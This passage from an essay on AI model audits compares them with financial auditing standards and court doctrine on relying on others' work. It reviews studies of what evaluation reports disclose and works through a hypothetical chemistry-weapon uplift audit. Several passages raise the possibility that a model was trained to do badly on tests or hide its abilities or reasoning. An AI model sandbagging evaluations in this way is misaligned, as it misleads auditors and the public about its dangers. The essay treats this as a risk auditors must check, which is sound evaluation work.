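These two standards forbid an auditor giving a clean opinion to mention its expert or the auditors of the subsidiaries, unless a law requires it. Mentioning them might lead a reader to think that the opinion was weaker than usual or that someone else shared responsibility for it. American rules also allow the lead auditor to decline responsibility for another firm's work if the lead auditor's report says so and states how large a part of the group that firm audited.

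A financial auditor may leave the work of others out of its report only when it has done enough to take responsibility for that work. An AI auditor that can't examine a developer's training records has not done enough, so the American practice of openly dividing responsibility suits it better. However, the developer's engineers, unlike a second audit firm, are not independent of the company under audit.

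### When the opinion must be qualified or withheld

Under ISA 705, the opinion depends on whether the auditor found an error or lacked evidence, and on how much of the accounts the problem affects.

| Problem | Material, but confined to part of the accounts | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion: the accounts are sound except for the stated matter | Adverse opinion: the accounts are not sound |
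| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion: the accounts are sound except for possible errors in the stated matter | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no opinion |

An AI auditor could use the same distinctions. Suppose it tested a chatbot's knowledge of chemistry thoroughly but could not examine how the company protects the model against theft. It could give a conclusion on misuse by customers and state that the conclusion doesn't cover misuse by anyone who steals the model. If it could not confirm that the model it tested was the one on sale, every result would be in doubt, and it should give no conclusion about the model on sale.

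Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite ISA 705 as a precedent. But ISA 705 is more cautious. When managers restrict the evidence, the auditor has to qualify its opinion, disclaim one or, in serious cases, resign if it can, but it does not have to conclude that the missing records are unfavourable. An adverse inference would put more pressure on developers to grant access, but it could also be wrong, particularly if the developer never collected the evidence. A disclaimer avoids that mistake and still denies the developer a favourable conclusion.

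### Where the comparison with AI fails

Financial auditors check a company's accounts against accounting rules the company had to follow. Accountants can give assurance on other subjects under the standard ISAE 3000, but only if there are suitable criteria that readers can also consult. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for the most capable AI systems. The Frontier Model Forum likewise reports a lack of technical standards for testing these systems' capabilities, which makes results from different assessors hard to compare.

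Without such criteria, auditors will find it hard to judge which errors are material. A financial auditor often starts with a materiality threshold of about 5% of a company's profit before tax and then adjusts it. No such convention exists for a grader that misses some harmful replies, so two careful auditors could find the same fault and disagree about whether to qualify their conclusions. An auditor can reduce this problem by setting a limit before testing begins, such as the maximum share of questions on which a model may give useful help, though it still has to justify that limit.

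Financial auditors also have more to lose than AI auditors. In the United States, investors who buy newly issued shares can sue the auditor if the accounts it certified were materially wrong, and the auditor has to show that it investigated reasonably. A public board inspects the auditors of listed companies and can bar them from the work. An AI auditor may lose its reputation or face a claim from its client, but someone harmed by the model usually has no contract with the auditor and would have a much less certain case. Readers therefore have less reason to assume that an AI auditor checked everything important before signing.

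Another difference is that outsiders hold records of much of a company's finances. An auditor can ask the company's bank for the account balance. A cloud provider could similarly confirm how much computing power a developer rented, but not whether training had taught a model to conceal its reasoning, for which the developer may be the only source.

The comparison between language models used as graders and human experts also has limits. An actuary usually has professional qualifications and has to follow technical standards, both of which ISA 500 lists as things to consider when evaluating an expert. A language model has no such qualifications or standards to follow, so an auditor has to measure its error rate directly.

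### The absent analyst

Courts have had to decide what it means for an expert to repeat someone else's results. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered a drug case in which a state laboratory analyst, Elizabeth Rast, had tested the seized substances but left the laboratory before the trial. Another analyst, Greggory Longoni, who had not taken part in the tests, testified in her place. He described her work based on her notes and report, then gave what he called his independent opinion that the substances included methamphetamine and marijuana.

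The Arizona courts had allowed this because, in their view, Rast's records only explained the basis of Longoni's opinion, so the jury was not being asked to accept them as true. The Supreme Court disagreed. If Rast had never run the tests, or had mixed up the samples, her notes would have given his opinion no support. When an absent analyst's statements support an expert's opinion only if they are true, the expert is conveying them as true.

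The Court still allowed some testimony of this kind. An expert may explain how a laboratory normally works, or say what would follow if certain facts were true, as long as the prosecution proves those facts in another way. The Court also left the Arizona courts to decide whether Rast's records were "testimonial", which roughly means that she made them for use as evidence in a prosecution. The defendant had a constitutional right to question her only if they were.

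That right protects people accused of crimes, so the decision places no duty on auditors. The reasoning still applies to what they write. Suppose an auditor states that a model is unlikely to be hiding its abilities, citing the developer's assurance that no training suppressed them. The auditor can't say it was merely reporting the assurance, because the assurance supports the conclusion only if it is true. The auditor has in effect vouched for it. To avoid that, the auditor can write a conditional conclusion, such as "If no training suppressed the model's abilities, these scores are a fair guide to what it can do." This is accurate, but readers still need other evidence that the condition holds.

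### What the guidance for AI audits asks for

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems, meaning their policies and procedures for developing or using AI responsibly. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for certifiers. Under that standard, a certifier stays responsible for work it contracts out and must tell its client that the audit relied on a sample of the available information. Certification concerns how a company manages AI, so a reader should not take it as a finding that a particular model is safe.

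The Frontier Model Forum's guide asks assessors to document their methods and be open about limitations and uncertainties. It notes that a test may be impossible to repeat exactly when the methods are secret. But it has no rule on what to disclose when an assessor accepts a developer's statement without checking it.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state what claim they are testing, which model, tools and safeguards they used, how many attempts and how much computing they allowed, and how they looked for problems that could distort the score. It treats broken questions and wrong answer keys as a standard risk. It also recommends describing a score as a lower bound if performance was still improving when the budget ran out. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, for example, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million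 improved performance by up to 59%.

Following this advice would make many reports clearer, but the playbook does not ask evaluators to say how they know what they report. An evaluator may state which version of a model it tested and which safeguards were active without disclosing that the developer is its only source for both. The playbook also does not cover written assurances about training. Its list of details is subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns", and it does not say who should decide whether a concern is justified.

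Brundage and colleagues come closest to a rule on unchecked inputs. They want each report to state its scope, level of assurance, reasoning, the auditor's reservations, and any exclusions and the reasons for them. Auditors would also have to list the assumptions they made in treating what they examined as representative of the whole company. If specialists do part of the work, a lead auditor would take responsibility for all of it, as under ISA 600. Their assurance level AAL-1 means that the auditor took the company's statements largely at face value, but it doesn't identify those statements. Their example of an AAL-1 conclusion gives the length of the test and the type of access, but not what the auditor had to take on trust.

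Two California bills focused on the auditors themselves. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report misconduct. An early version of SB 813, also from 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. A register may help the public identify bad auditors, but readers of an honest auditor's report still need to know which statements the auditor accepted without checking. A legal defence makes this disclosure more important, since an injured person could lose a case because a certifier believed a false statement.

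### What evaluation reports disclose in practice

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, published between October 2023 and February 2025. Some came from developers and others from outside bodies such as METR, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers gave each report 0, 1 or 2 points for how fully it covered nine kinds of information. They also checked whether 21 governance documents, including laws and company policies, required or recommended reporting the same information.

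| Information | Reports that covered it at all, of 20 | Reports that covered it fully, of 20 | Governance documents that asked for it, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limitations | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Assumptions | 12 | 0 | 7 |
| Auditors' access, time and computing power | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Choice of auditors, payment and conflicts of interest | 3 | 0 | 8 |

The reports disclosed general limitations much better than they stated their assumptions. An auditor can easily write that testing was limited, and that sentence would fit any report. To state an assumption, the auditor has to work out what its conclusion depends on. Researchers have been asking for this for some time. Staufer and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers on AI evaluation, and 23 argued strongly for reporting assumptions, although the review counted assumptions about how people will use a system as well as assumptions about evidence.

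Even the three reports that disclosed information about selection, payment or conflicts of interest mostly did so for people hired to take the tests for comparison with the model, not for the auditors. None of the 20 reports specified what change would make its findings out of date.

The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the work. A report that said nobody had reviewed it, and explained why, could get full marks for its account of the review. The three-point scale also hides many differences. The sample ends before METR began publishing its assurance checklists in August 2025, so practice among outside evaluators may have improved since.

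Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, looked more closely at three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They checked the reports' accounts of chemical and biological tests against STREAM, a checklist of what outsiders need to know to interpret such tests. Several of its items concern work by others, such as who graded the answers, how the grading criteria were checked, and whether an automatic grader was compared with human graders.

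For 16 of 23 criteria, at least one report gave the minimum information for at least one test. No report did so for the other seven, and only eight criteria were fully met in any report. No single test came close to combining the best practices of all three companies. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. The best figure for Opus 4 was 11 of 23, and for Gemini 5 of 19. No report gave an example question, a full account of how testers had tried to bring out the model's abilities, or a specific result that would have refuted its conclusion about those abilities.

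Two of the researchers usually scored each test separately, then all three settled disagreements and invited the companies to object. They are hardly neutral about the checklist, since McCaslin helped create it. The three reports were also among the most detailed available, so they probably make the industry look more open than it was. But the developers had published them before STREAM existed and could not have written them to satisfy it.

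Small omissions can change how a reader understands a result. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI disclosed which format it used, and it could not have mentioned SecureBio's recommendation, which was published later. But an auditor who reused the 59% without asking which version SecureBio recommended would have missed the improvement.

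### A worked disclosure

Suppose the auditor in the imaginary audit of a chatbot that might help an untrained person make a chemical weapon adds a few checks to the original three weeks of work. The auditor tests the version without safeguards on the chemists' questions, a second language model grades 4,000 replies, and 2% of them turn out to be useful to an attacker. The auditor could then publish the following table.

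| Load-bearing input | Source | What the auditor checked | If it were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The version without safeguards is as capable as the version for release | Signed statement from the developer | Gave both versions 200 harmless chemistry questions; both got about 80% right | The low score would tell readers little about the chatbot on sale, and the auditor would withdraw its conclusion |
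| No training taught the chatbot to do badly on such tests | Written answer from the developer | Interviewed one engineer, who agreed; saw no training records | The auditor would withdraw its conclusion |
| The questions cover the steps that usually stop an amateur | Outside chemists, who had never seen the chatbot | Nothing | The auditor could say only that the chatbot did badly on these questions |
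| The grading model recognises useful replies | A language model, using the chemists' scoring guide | A chemist graded 50 random replies without seeing the labels or the guide, and agreed with every label | The 2% could be too low; even after this check, about 240 of the 4,000 labels might be wrong |
| Customers will get the version that the auditor was shown | Promise from the developer | Nothing before release; will send 100 prompts through a customer account afterwards | The conclusion would apply only to the version shown to the auditor |

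The figure of 240 comes from the rule for a clean sample. Even if a check of 50 replies finds no mistakes, the error rate could be as high as about 6%. If most of those mistakes were useful replies labelled useless, the true share of useful replies could be about 8% instead of 2%. A reader who would worry at 5% can see that the auditor needs to check more labels.

The table omits the developer's report on its filter, because the audit's conclusion would depend on that report only if the chatbot turned out to have the dangerous knowledge. It also omits the developer's classification of the chatbot as below the danger threshold. That classification belongs in the description of the audit's scope, because it limited the audit to three weeks.

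The table also shows the auditor where to spend its next day of work. It has checked nothing about whether the questions cover an amateur's main obstacles, although its broad conclusion depends on this. By the reasoning of ISA 705, it should not give that conclusion yet. It could ask another chemist to list the obstacles without seeing the questions, and then compare the list with them. If it can't find a chemist, it has to claim less. The published conclusion might then read:

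"In three weeks of testing, the version without safeguards gave useful replies to about 2% of the questions. We did not establish that the questions cover everything an untrained person would need. If the developer's statements about its training and the two versions are true, we would expect the version planned for release to give similar results without its safeguards."

This is less reassuring than "no evidence of substantial help", but a reader can tell what would overturn it. If a former employee later reveals that the developer trained the chatbot to fail chemistry tests, readers will know whether the audit's conclusion still holds.

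### Secrets and long lists of caveats

A developer may object that competitors could learn from such a table how the company trains its models, or that attackers could learn which protections nobody has tested. This is a good reason to withhold the contents of some inputs, but the auditor can usually name an input and describe its check without revealing the details. METR, for instance, published the questions it had put to Anthropic but kept the answers private. No row in the chemistry table includes a question about poisons or a fact about the chatbot's design.

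When a detail has to stay secret, someone else can confirm it. Reed and colleagues followed STREAM's rule that a developer may withhold sensitive details if a third party attests to them. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. The public then has to trust whoever gives the confirmation, so this works best if the developer doesn't choose or pay that person. If even naming an input would help an attacker, the auditor can say how many inputs it left out and whether any of them could reverse the conclusion.

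The other objection is that auditors will protect themselves by listing everything that might conceivably be wrong, and readers will learn to skip the list. This could easily happen. Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten people who work on evaluations, and some said that policymakers read the reports only at a high level because they lack time and technical knowledge. Fuller reporting also takes time, and auditors may already have too little for testing.

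The last column of the table, which states how the conclusion would change if the input were wrong, does the most to prevent a useless list. "The developer's information may be incomplete" is true of every audit, but the auditor can't say how the conclusion would change without specifying which information is meant. If the conclusion wouldn't change, the entry doesn't belong in the table. The chemistry audit needs only five rows, and its auditor should have identified most of them before testing began in order to decide what to check. The inputs that could reverse the conclusion should be in the same paragraph as the conclusion, because some readers will never reach the table.

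An auditor might use the table as an excuse, writing "Nothing" in every row and publishing a favourable conclusion anyway. Under ISA 580, financial auditors can't substitute managers' statements for other evidence, even if they disclose that they relied on them. AI auditors could adopt a similar rule. If an input could reverse the conclusion and the auditor has done nothing to test it, the auditor should state the conclusion only as a conditional or leave it out.
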